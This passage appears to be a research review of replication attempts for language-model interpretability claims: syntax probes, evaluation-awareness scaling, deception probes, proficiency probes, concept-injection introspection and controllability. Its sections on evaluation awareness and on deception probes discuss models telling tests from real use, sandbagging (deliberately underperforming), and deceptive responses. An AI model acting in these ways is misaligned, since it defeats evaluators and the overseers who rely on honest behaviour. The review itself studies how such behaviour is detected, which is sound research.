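The study also compared sentences within each model. In just 8 of the 67 sets of pairs, at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right. The original finding that a probe can recover trees held in many more models, but it is doubtful that a probe's score measures how well a model handles grammar.

### Evaluation awareness and model size

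Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier work had found a signal of it in the activations of one model with 70 billion parameters. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that the signal grows with model size as a power law, across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They suggested that the law could be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

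Each probe was built from 203 questions about being evaluated, then tested on 400 other prompts. A model's score was the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Even a meaningless probe would score above zero, because the distance can't be negative and picking the best layer inflates it.

Noël estimated how much of each score this search could produce and subtracted that amount. The share was typically 30%, but it hardly depended on model size, so the correlation between size and score fell only slightly, from 0.600 to 0.561.

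The correlation of 0.600 was never very precise, though. If the 15 models are independent, its 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.85. The paper also lists only ten models in the four families it kept, and with ten models the same correlation would have a two-sided p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.02. The evidence for a power law in particular is a smoothed line through these scores, and many other rising curves would fit them about as well.

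Chaudhary and colleagues left a fifth family, Qwen, out of the main analysis because its smaller models scored unusually high. They suspected that Qwen's training data included test data, and they published its results in an appendix. But the smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones with only 18 of Noël's 36 pairs of prompt wordings. If the small models had memorised the test data, they should have scored high with nearly all of them. The reason for excluding a family can therefore depend on prompt wording, although contamination remains possible here.

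The direction of the trend also depended on the wording in two further families. Correlations with model size ranged from −0.62 to nearly +1 in six sizes of Qwen3, and from −0.84 to nearly +1 in four sizes of OLMo 2. Correlations based on so few models can easily be extreme. But when Noël repeated the original Qwen analysis on separate halves of the test prompts, the same wordings tended to give the same slopes, so the differences between wordings weren't just noise. Most wordings gave a positive trend in every family, so there may still be a weak tendency for larger models to score higher.

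The trend is more certain than the meaning of the score. A classifier using only word counts separated the 400 test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, because most of the "evaluation" prompts were multiple-choice questions and the non-evaluation prompts were ordinary requests. Larger models might simply represent that difference in format more clearly. Testing this would require running many prompt wordings on the original models, including the one with 70 billion parameters, and Noël hasn't done that.

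Noël also examined a study of 11 models which reported that the best layer for this signal shifts with model size. Resampling the test prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network, and in one case 83%. The best layer may shift with model size, but its position is too uncertain to show this.

### Deception probes on new data

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained linear probes to separate honest from deceptive responses in Llama 3.3 70B. It reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. An independent researcher recalculated nine of these values exactly from the released scores, then applied the method to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

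The new test used three data sets, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes tested on the same data set they were trained on had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Probes tested on a different data set had an average AUROC of 0.468 over 30 combinations.

Some probes were reliably wrong, even though that average makes them look as if they were guessing. Probes trained on role-play usually ranked honest responses in the sandbagging data as more deceptive than the deceptive ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 in the five models. The other 25 combinations averaged 0.52. An AUROC of 0.2 means that the activations contain information about the label, but the probe's scores run in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would fix this, but only someone who already had labelled sandbagging examples would know to do it.

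The most likely cause is the difference in format. The role-play data are free conversations, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. A probe could separate the sandbagging responses almost perfectly even in the smallest model. Agreement between the five models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were all given the same responses.

The 70-billion-parameter model had also written all those responses. The five small models were processing another model's deception, so the test can't show whether they represent their own, and it doesn't contradict Apollo's numbers. But it undermines the idea that the probes found one general direction for deception in these models.

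### Language proficiency in seven models

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested whether activations reveal how well a writer knows a foreign language, using seven models and nine collections of learners' essays in seven languages. Earlier studies had mostly tested their classifiers on essays from the same collections they had trained on.

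The researchers scored agreement with the official proficiency levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger penalties for larger errors. They also trained a simple classifier that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| | Essays from the same collections | A collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average over seven models | 0.587 | 0.379 |
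| Simple length classifier | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Lead of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The true lead on new collections may be even smaller, since the seven model averages in the paper's full results have a mean of about 0.36, not 0.379. By those averages, all seven models beat the length classifier on familiar collections, but only five did on new ones. If the models were independent, a one-sided sign test would give p = 0.008 for familiar collections and p = 0.23 for new ones. All seven also beat the classifier on new collections if each is scored at its best layer, but that reintroduces layer-selection bias.

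Probes can do well on familiar collections by identifying where an essay came from. For example, only two of the 806 Italian essays are above the lower intermediate level, so a probe that detects Italian can rule out the higher levels without measuring the quality of the writing.

However, part of the drop may come from the scoring. In the Arabic collection, 191 of 209 essays belong to two neighbouring levels. Agreement beyond chance is harder to achieve when the levels vary so little, even for a probe that makes only small errors. The length classifier also lost about a quarter of its score, which fits this explanation. In the retest, the probes kept some ability to judge new essays but lost most of their advantage over counting words and letters.

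### Injecting a concept

The longest run of replications tested an intervention rather than a probe. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic introduced concept injection in late 2025, in work published as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added the pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. He knew what he had added, so he could check the answer.

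A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection, named the concept, did both before its own text could give the concept away, and remained coherent. The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of 50 concepts at the layer and injection strength that worked best. Other Claude models did worse.

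Outsiders can't inject anything into Claude, so they have to use open models. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports an attempt on one of the largest. The model never met all four criteria in 400 trials, and it never claimed to notice an injection in 80 trials without one. Under weak injections it wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, while under strong ones it named the concept but wrote nonsense.

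If the 400 trials were independent, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 1%. But the trials covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. If a fifth of concepts always worked in a given model and the rest never did, two concepts chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time, however many trials the researcher ran. The two concepts weren't chosen at random, since both had worked in Claude, but nobody knows whether concepts that work in Claude should also work in Llama.

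The author also had to compress the model to fit it on rented hardware, and says this might have disrupted the effect. Given these limits, the result is good evidence against the claim that any large, fully trained model can do this easily. It is weak evidence for the author's tentative explanation that the ability comes from Anthropic's training, because the model that failed differs from Claude in many ways, and we can't tell from one model which difference matters.

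The four criteria also combine separate abilities. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested two large open models and found that both could often detect an injection but not identify the injected concept. Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", whatever the concept, which suggests that they were falling back on a common word. Lindsey's result therefore held in these models for detection but not for identification, a difference that the combined score alone would not show.

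Detection also depends on the prompt. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, explaining in the prompt how a model might sense its earlier activations raised the detection rate to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Testing with a single prompt format can therefore make an ability look absent.

Even when a model correctly reports an injection, the injection might only have made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection, and argues that current open models fail the test for introspection. The 32-billion-parameter study found smaller shifts on its control questions, and Lederman and Mahowald found that the general bias towards "yes" appears at some layers and not others. The results may therefore disagree partly because the researchers injected the concept at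 different layers.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of open models and tested several such alternative explanations. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. He considers the question open because the most promising candidates are closed models that only their developers can test. That seems a fair reading. The behaviour occurs outside Claude, at least in part, but better controls have weakened the evidence that it reflects access to an internal state.

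### An effect that held

Another of Lindsey's experiments has replicated better. He asked models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. Activations represented aquariums more strongly when the models were told to think about them than when they were told not to. This effect of instructions on activations, often called controllability, has since appeared in 14 models from three families.

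The design helps to explain why. Both instructions mention aquariums, so the word alone can't produce the difference. The researcher compares two conditions within one model rather than scores between models. The model also doesn't have to describe what happened, the step where most open models fail in concept injection.

Results from fourteen models in three families are still limited evidence about other families. Calling the effect "control" also claims more than was measured, since a model might represent aquariums more strongly simply because "think about" marks a topic as relevant. In Aoki and colleagues' feedback experiment, where the instructions didn't name the concept, the activations often moved in the wrong direction. The results therefore seem to support a robust effect of explicit instructions, but not a general ability to regulate activations.

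### Which warning signs were visible

Most of these problems could have been spotted from the original design:

| Claim | Visible beforehand | What held | What failed or remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax probes measure a model's grammar | Good trees needn't mean good grammar | Probes recover trees in many models | No clear link to grammar scores |
| Evaluation awareness grows with size | One set of prompts, best layer only, one family left out | A positive trend after correction for the layer search | The trend can reverse with new wording |
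| A probe detects deception in general | One model, data sets with different formats | High scores within each data set | Transfer between data sets |
| Activations reveal language proficiency | Training and test essays from the same collections | A small lead over text length | Most of the original lead |
| Models can report injected concepts | One company's models, best settings only | Detection in some open models | Naming the concept, and whether this is introspection |
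| Instructions control activations | Few families | The effect recurs in 14 models | Whether "control" is the right description |

Missing or weak controls undermined findings more than small numbers of models did. Testing deception probes on 50 models with the same three data sets would have given very consistent results without solving the problem of format. The number of models mattered most when the claim was about models themselves, as with the trend with model size and the idea that large models in general can introspect.

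These signs are easier to see in hindsight, though. Nearly every probing study uses few model families or one style of prompt, including studies whose findings would hold up. Judging how well a warning sign predicts failure also requires knowing how often findings with the same sign hold up, and six cases can't provide that.

The cases are also a biased selection. Researchers are more likely to retest a claim that is famous or looks doubtful, and a failed replication makes a more interesting paper than a successful one. Successful replications often go unnoticed because they are a routine first step in a study of something else, as the recovered trees were in the study of 32 models. The cases also overlap, because most of them include Llama or Qwen models. They therefore can't be used to calculate a replication rate for probing that is comparable to the 55% from the social sciences.

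The retests also have weaknesses. The Llama study tested only two concepts, and the deception study used borrowed text. A better estimate would require a project like the one in the social sciences, which draws claims from a defined set of papers, fixes the tests in advance and publishes every result. This would be much cheaper for probes than for experiments on people, because many of the models, prompts and programs are already public.
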